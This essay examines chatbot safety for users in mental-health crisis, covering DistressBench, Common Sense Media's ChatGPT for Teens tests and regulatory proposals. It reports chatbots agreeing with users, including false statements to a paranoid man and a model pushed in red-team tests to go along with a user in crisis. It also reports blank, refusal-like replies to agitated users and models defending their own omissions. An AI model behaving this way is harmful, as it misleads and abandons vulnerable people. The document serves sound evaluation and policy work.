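*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but much less reliable at referring people to help. The research was apparently Scale AI's DistressBench, which tested 25 models.

A clinician gives each item on a DistressBench checklist a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the share of the checklist's total weight that it earns, so a reply that satisfies items worth 84 out of 120 scores 70%. Three AI judges decide by majority whether the reply satisfies each item. Rein and colleagues chose this panel from 455 possible combinations because it agreed best with the clinicians.

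The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The clinicians' own answers scored 98.7%, though only the clinicians could see the checklist. The median model scored high on avoiding harm (94.5%) and avoiding moralising (98.2%), but much lower on telling people where to get help (70.3%) and calming the situation (46%). Older safety tests, which mostly checked whether a model refused a dangerous request, would have missed these weaknesses.

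In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it then missed at least one step that the clinician wanted for getting help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to a human being, though often a general one where the clinician had wanted a particular service. The other 5.5% offered none, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis. "Often fail to help" is therefore too harsh, but 2% is not negligible. If real conversations resembled the simulated ones, it would be about 26,000 out of 1.35 million people a week.

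The models could usually have given better replies. Rein and colleagues showed most of them one of their own failed replies beside another that satisfied the item the first had missed. The models nearly always identified which reply satisfied the item when given its wording, but usually chose their own reply without it. When they were asked for reasons, their explanations often justified the omission. This fits RAND's earlier finding that models could judge replies well, and it suggests that developers have trained them to a different standard from the clinicians'. The clinicians' standard is not necessarily right, but developers could at least discuss the disagreement with them.

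Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts overall, but in 34.2% when the user was becoming agitated and only 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. Some filter was evidently reacting to hostility more than to danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to access the model had applied it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned blank replies in 1.7% of attempts. A person in crisis who gets no answer may feel ignored, but a test that rewarded refusals would have counted every blank reply as safe.

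One weakness of DistressBench is that longer replies satisfy more items. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice as many as the typical model, and fell from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Samaritans advises platforms to send people in distress concise messages, and few people in a crisis will want to read that much. The adjustment may penalize length too much, since a safety plan takes space, but a developer that trained its model only to raise its unadjusted score would probably make the replies too long.

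The scores are also only weakly related to clinicians' overall opinion of a reply. Replies that a clinician would have sent satisfied 66.5% of the items on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not have sent. Rein and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of the care a user receives.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of protections and study features that ChatGPT turns on when it knows or suspects that a user is between 13 and 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media said in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a separate experience for minors was the right direction. The institute had tested ChatGPT that summer, so it could send the same prompts again to see what the new version had changed.

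Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 tests, about half of them before the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 different prompts about mental health should get a crisis resource in reply. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies that... | Before launch | After launch |
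|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |
| Asked a question | Nearly all | 13% |

ChatGPT did better on suicide and self-harm prompts than these averages, which cover many conditions. It gave some resource in 88% of its replies to those prompts both before and after the launch, but the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. ChatGPT missed the Institute's 95% pass mark for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. The Institute rated the product an unacceptable risk.

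The results are more mixed than that rating implies. The reviewing clinicians found much of what ChatGPT told teenagers sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT generally did not provide dangerous information. It also recommended telling a trusted adult more often, which the "any resource" figure leaves out. A parent or teacher is the best person for many 13-year-olds to tell, but a hotline matters more for a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

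The disappearance of questions is more worrying. Asking whether someone is safe now is basic crisis practice, and without an answer, the urgency of the situation is a guess. The new replies were about half as long as the old ones, which may explain part of the decline. Keeping replies short is good advice when the reader is in distress, but here it seems to have displaced other good advice. The replies also became harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts.

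OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not explain all of these differences. The Institute also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed. This omission matters more for judgments of a reply's quality than for whether the reply named a hotline.

In the Institute's separate test of parental alerts, more than a dozen new accounts produced none. Its main tests, which lasted weeks, produced four. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other after three days. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the subject, but neither showed when the conversation had taken place. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious a single chat is. It also noted that some AI mental health apps for teenagers telephoned a parent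 within 15 minutes.

OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment and replied that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. This could explain some of the missing alerts, but the Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, so it stood by its interpretation. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages after this exchange, so parents who linked accounts before then would have had no reason to expect a delay.

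The protections also depend on ChatGPT identifying a user's age. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13 but never switched the account to the teen version.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said parents would hear that ChatGPT "will tell you if your kid is in trouble" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). A parent who believes this may watch their child less closely, so an unreliable alert could be worse than none.

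### Why long conversations are harder to test

Many tests send a chatbot one message and grade one reply. A model that answers safely 99% of the time would do very well on such a test, but if each failure were independent, it would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving at least one unsafe answer over 100 replies. In practice, a chatbot's earlier replies become part of its input, so one unsafe reply can make another more likely.

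Warning signs can also be spread over many messages, as the chatbot comes to act like a loyal friend who agrees with everything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the complete chats of a man who had spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while talking to ChatGPT. Adler found that the chatbot had repeatedly made false statements to the man (Fortune, 2025), a pattern that a single prompt could not have revealed.

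Models scored lower on DistressBench's longer exchanges (68.5%) than on its single messages (74.2%). But nearly all the longer exchanges had only three messages from the user, and those messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers could not tell whether the models got worse as the conversations went on or the longer conversations were harder.

In a separate exercise, testers tried to get one small Google model to respond badly in conversations of about 40 exchanges each. They succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations, most often by getting it to go along with a user in crisis. The testers were skilled and persistent, so the rate is a poor guide to what happens with ordinary users, but the exercise shows that short tests can miss such failures.

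Simulated users are a reasonable compromise for testing how chatbots respond to suicidal people. Belli and Chekroud (2026) introduced VERA-MH, a test in which one chatbot plays a person with suicidal thoughts and another responds. Transluce uses a similar method. The simulated user can react to each reply, and researchers can repeat the conversation with every new model without exposing anyone to harm. However, a simulated user may disclose suicidal thoughts more readily than a real person would.

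### Effects on users and on deaths

None of these tests can show whether better replies save lives, because nobody in them is at risk. A review in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, which John Torous co-wrote, found 119 papers on the possible mental health harms of chatbots. It identified 22 types of harm, but it remained unclear how often several of the main chatbot failings occur and how they affect users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026).

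Measuring deaths directly would be very difficult. Suppose 3.5% of the people in a trial would die by suicide within two years, in line with Robert Litman's estimate for people at high risk, and better replies reduced that rate by a tenth. The trial would need about 41,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would need to know which participants had died, and no ethics board would let it withhold a promising safeguard from half of them.

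A smaller trial could compare two replies that clinicians consider equally safe. It could measure how many people contacted a helpline afterwards, or whether their suicidal thoughts had eased a day later, much as researchers did with stories of recovery. Participants would have to give informed consent, which Torous had already asked Facebook to obtain from its users when it began screening their posts.

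## Should AI developers be bound to follow health advice?

Clinicians can advise a developer that its chatbot should ask suicidal teenagers whether they are safe. If the next version stops asking, the clinicians can't reverse the change, and the developer doesn't have to explain it to them. Health organisations increasingly want to make developers accountable for such decisions.

To be accountable, a developer must answer to someone outside the company who can check the evidence, and it must face a consequence if it fails. American psychologists are accountable in this sense, because a state licensing board can examine their records and take away their licence. The coroner in Molly Russell's case could demand a reply from Meta, but had no power to check whether its safeguards worked or to penalise it if they didn't.

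A law could require a developer to test its chatbot against health advice and disclose the results, while leaving it free to reject a particular recommendation for a good reason. This would demand less than making it follow all the advice, and most of what health bodies now propose is of this kind.

### What health bodies are asking for

IASP's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (May 2026) argued that rules on AI did not yet adequately reflect the evidence on suicide prevention. After its Geneva event, IASP called for regulation to cover the design of AI systems as well as individual prompts and content, and for young people to be partners in the work. Its AI taskforce is to produce policy briefs, position statements and guidance, paying particular attention to poorer countries, where IASP says regulation and local evidence can be limited. These aims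 are still too broad to judge whether a developer has met them.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) calls for independent audits, before release, of any AI model intended for wellness or mental health support. A general-purpose chatbot might fall outside that recommendation, since its developer can say it was built for something else. But the association also wants lawmakers to require independent testing of any AI system that children can use, which would cover most of the popular chatbots. It also asks for well-tested crisis procedures and access to company data for independent researchers.

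On 6 November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted strong evidence before release, close monitoring afterwards, and a clear way for patients and clinicians to report harm. They were much more wary of chatbots that would diagnose people without a clinician. For children, they wanted large trials run by specialists, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

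However, the meeting excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, in which millions of people were already confiding. The committee was setting a high standard for a kind of product the agency had yet to authorise. At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports that more than 30 experts at a WHO-supported workshop in January 2026 wanted governments, health systems and industry to treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whatever the product's purpose. They also recommended monitoring its long-term effects, such as emotional dependence. These are the workshop's recommendations and do not bind WHO's member states.

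The newest of these bodies is the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Fairplay helped to launch it in February as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition (Fairplay, 2026). The coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 19 and 20 October (AI Psychological Research Coalition, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). Lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended as well as psychologists (Chatterjee, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, 2026).

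The fullest account is SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, the first of which includes crises and deaths. They planned to share research infrastructure and continually update a review of the evidence. Policy, legal and public health organisations also promised to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing. A developer may question the coalition's neutrality, because several of its backers are campaigning groups and it describes its literature review as an effort to bridge research and advocacy.

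The agreement between these bodies is less significant because some people contributed to more than one of them. Mitch Prinstein, a senior figure at the American Psychological Association, helped found the coalition. Patricia Arean, who sat on the panel for the association's advisory, also presented to the FDA's committee.

### The argument in four premises

The case for binding developers can be set out as follows:

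1. The developer controls what its chatbot says.
2. Health experts know enough to say which replies are safer.
3. Companies tend to set voluntary advice aside when following it is costly.
4. Outside duties would improve matters without doing greater harm.

If all four are true, it is hard to justify leaving the matter to the developer.

### Control over a chatbot's replies

The first premise seems too strong, because a chatbot can answer the same message in different ways and no developer can foresee every reply. Liying Wang, a digital health researcher at Florida State University, told Scienceline that the technology was unpredictable. Users also steer the conversation, as OpenAI emphasised when it said Adam Raine had evaded its safeguards.

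A developer can control how often its chatbot fails even if it can't predict each failure, because it chooses the training data, the tests and the release date. Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed suicide, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the rate of dangerous replies. A fair rule would therefore judge a developer on that rate and on how it responds to failures, rather than treat every dangerous reply as a breach.

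Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, took a similar view at the FDA meeting. He warned against expecting perfection and compared chatbots to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers. He still thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when their product directly causes harm.

Control is harder to assign when one company builds its product on another's model. It would be sensible for the model's developer to test the model and for the company building on it to test the finished product, since new instructions or a missing helpline banner can make a safe model less safe.

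A different kind of objection concerns adults' autonomy, since an adult may want to talk about death without being interrupted or referred elsewhere. A passage in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that the only human who must stay "in the loop" is the user. This is a good argument against ending conversations or alerting relatives without consent, but a poor one against testing, because an adult who chooses to confide in a chatbot has no practical way to find out how it treats people in a crisis.

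### Whether health experts know enough

Critics of the second premise can point to disagreement among the experts. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed about which ones were desirable. Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate over whether clinicians should sort people by risk at all. Someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they did not mention, while someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in distress and may suffer from unnecessary treatment.

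Expert advice can also conflict. The American Psychological Association recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't come to believe they have a continuing relationship with it. Clinicians who advised OpenAI helped design the safety summaries that let ChatGPT remember warning signs. Both ideas are reasonable, so developers required by law to follow "expert advice" would have to guess which advice to follow.

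Most of the advice is also based on interactions between people. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists applying such guidance to chatbots among the field's unsolved problems, and notes that some legal requirements may contradict one another or lack evidence.

In testimony to the US Senate, Prinstein (2025) answered the complaint that the evidence is thin by saying that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". He was discussing young people's development, but the point is stronger for suicide, because a trial large enough to detect a change in deaths may never take place. If regulators waited for one, they would in effect be choosing to leave developers alone.

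Experts agree on some basics: a chatbot should not describe methods or encourage suicide, it should recognise an explicit statement of intent, and it should offer a person at risk some route to human help. That is enough to set a minimum standard but not to script a chatbot's responses. Lawmakers should leave questions such as how long a chatbot should remember a warning sign to guidance that experts can revise.

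### Companies that took advice voluntarily

Some companies have followed expert advice without a law requiring it. Facebook banned graphic self-harm images in 2019 after consulting experts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association to produce guidance for families and clinicians and to hear from young people. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) reports that the company worked with more than 260 mental health experts, and lists features such as one-click access to hotlines and reminders to take a break. The association had recommended similar features in November 2025.

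These examples show that companies sometimes listen, but the third premise is about costly advice. One-click hotlines cost OpenAI little. Facebook banned the images when it was already under intense pressure from the press and a minister. Even the idea of break reminders had stalled inside the company for months.

A better objection is that compulsion could spoil a cooperative relationship, because engineers may be more open with a clinician who is trying to help than with one who might report them. But cooperation can also weaken outside scrutiny. The August announcement quotes Sara Johansen as OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. She appears to be the same Johansen who previously sat on the company's advisory council and whose name was gone from the council's page by June. Hiring her may well have given health expertise more influence inside OpenAI, but an employee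 can't provide the independent scrutiny expected of an outside adviser.

Partnership on AI held its workshop in OpenAI's offices. Two months later in Geneva, IASP kept technology companies off its panels to preserve an independent discussion. Developers need both kinds of meeting, because outsiders can criticise more freely but may know less about how the product works. A legal minimum would not prevent either kind.

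### When a safeguard drives people away

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. A developer that faces a fine for missing a crisis may show a helpline number after every sad remark. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts. She was discussing alerts on clinicians' dashboards, but a user who has seen the same helpline message 20 times may ignore it too.

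Some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to talk to a person. The American Psychological Association cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious or important with an AI companion than with a person. The association adds that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people in unsafe homes. Prinstein, who surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state, said children were using chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents and teachers, according to SmarterArticles.

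A duty to alert parents could backfire if it stops suicidal teenagers from confiding in chatbots. Suppose 1,000 suicidal teenagers confide in a chatbot, and its replies lead 10% of them to get help. If compulsory alerts raised the rate to 15%, 150 would get help instead of 100. But if the alerts made more than a third of the teenagers stop confiding, fewer than 100 would get help. Nobody seems to know how many would stop, so a regulator should find out before imposing such a duty.

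Other users have nowhere else to go for help. Caroline Harroe, who runs the British charity Harmless, argues in *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) that loneliness and a lack of human support drive people to chatbots. Saisha M of the Mariwala Health Initiative told the Geneva event that a referral has limited value where there is no working health service. This matters because 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO figures that Saltz and Leibowicz cite.

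More referrals mean more work for helplines, even in a rich country. An Irish messaging service reported that chatbots were sending it more young people, who were more distressed and took longer to calm (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). The service needs more staff whether the chatbots made these young people more distressed or simply referred people it would not otherwise have reached.

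These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a particular action, such as showing a phone number or calling a parent. They are much weaker against duties to test a chatbot, disclose the results and fix what the tests find, which need not affect a user's privacy. Harroe herself wants governments to regulate platforms "aggressively", while also dealing with poverty and isolation. The four premises therefore support binding developers to a short list of safety requirements and to outside scrutiny, but not to every recommendation from a health body.

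### Six proposals and the cases they might have changed

The proposals differ in how much accountability they would create.

| Proposal | Whom the developer answers to | What outsiders could check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide-prevention seat on its advisory council | Nobody outside | Nothing new | None |
| Comply or explain | A public body | The developer's reasons | Criticism, unless the law adds a fine |
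| Testing before release | An independent tester | The test results | A delayed release, if a pass is compulsory |
| Researchers' access to data | Researchers, informally | What happens in real conversations | None directly |
| Incident reports | A health body | Reported harms | Only what that body has the power to impose |
| Monitoring after release | A regulator | Whether the product is getting worse | Restriction or withdrawal |

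A council seat for a suicide-prevention specialist is the easiest reform to arrange. The WHO workshop's call for mental health experts and people with lived experience to help design AI tools supports the idea. OpenAI's council had no such specialist, but one more member would hardly have stopped the plan for erotic content, which the whole council opposed. A specialist might have had more influence on the alerts to parents, for example by asking how soon the alerts arrived and what would happen to a teenager who feared a parent. The seat would be more useful if a body such as IASP filled it.

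Related forms of comply or explain already exist in the replies that English coroners can demand and in Ofcom's codes. If the rule had applied when Meta lifted its ban on Instagram's cosmetic filters, Meta would have had to publish its experts' concerns and its reasons for overruling them. Mark Zuckerberg might still have made the same decision, but parents would have learned about it without a trial. A company might avoid asking for advice it could have to publish, so the duty should apply to recommendations from a public health body, which are made whether or not the company consults anyone.

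The American Psychological Association is the main advocate of independent testing before release. Common Sense Media's testers found only after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens that the new version named a hotline less often in reply to prompts about suicide and self-harm. Earlier testing could have allowed OpenAI to correct this before any teenager used the new version.

Compulsory testing can also delay improvements, leaving users with a less safe model while they wait for a safer one. The test should therefore be quick, and the regulator should compare the new version with the one already in use. Participants in a WHO forum on AI in health said that responsible use sometimes requires a willingness to delay or reject a tool, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. Delay or rejection seems right for a model that responds worse than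 its predecessor to users in crisis.

Researchers need data from real users, because the simulated conversations that testers use can't show what happens to a user afterwards. Prinstein (2025), in *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record*, asked Congress to guarantee access to anonymised conversations, details of training data and, with users' full consent, a way to link conversations to surveys or health records. Senator Chris Coons, who co-leads a bill on access to social media data, told Prinstein that he was preparing a similar bill for AI.

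With this kind of access, researchers could have used linked records to find out whether Facebook's suicide detection helped the people it flagged, by comparing people whose posts fell just above the threshold for a review with people whose posts fell just below it. Crisis Text Line's experience with Loris shows that removing names is not enough to win users' trust, so a law should also forbid commercial use of the data.

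Incident reports would work somewhat like reports of a medicine's side effects. The FDA's committee wanted patients and clinicians to be able to submit them, and two speakers at its meeting, Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie, proposed a national registry. California's SB 243 will require a narrower kind of report, in which companies count their crisis referrals. If families and doctors had been sending incident reports to a health body in early 2025, that body might have noticed a pattern and told OpenAI to search conversations for signs of self-harm, which the company's investigators were not yet doing.

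The total number of suicides among a chatbot's users would be easy to misread. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, about 11% of the world's population. At the global average rate, nearly 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A health body would therefore need to read what the chatbot said in each reported case, and would learn more from a cluster of similar replies than from a count of deaths.

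Monitoring after release would probably have made the biggest difference in the case of Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot. Its supplier had added generative AI months before an activist exposed its harmful advice, and regular checks could have found the problem first. The FDA's committee wanted developers of medical chatbots to watch for this kind of change in behaviour or purpose.

The checks need not be enormous. The American Psychological Association recommends that people continually audit a representative sample of conversations. If 1% of a chatbot's replies to users at risk were unsafe, auditors who read 300 of those replies, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe reply. The sample would have to include conversations that the developer's software had not flagged, so that auditors could find the ones it missed. Because these conversations include some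 of the most private things people write, the law would have to restrict who could audit them and what auditors could keep.

It is unclear whether the FDA could do this work. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA meeting that the agency was understaffed and that the products changed too often to evaluate easily. Jacobson suggested that developers run the tests continually while the FDA audits their process. This is more practical, but it resembles the UK arrangement in which platforms rated their own risks and none admitted to a high risk for children. A useful addition, proposed by Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT, would require developers to provide an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients can run simulated crises. Transluce had to rely on companies' goodwill for part of its access.

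Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that once the FDA has authorised a chatbot, the company might use that approval as a defence when an injured user sues. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that authorisation does not block a lawsuit. Developers would then still have a reason to fix dangers the regulator had missed.
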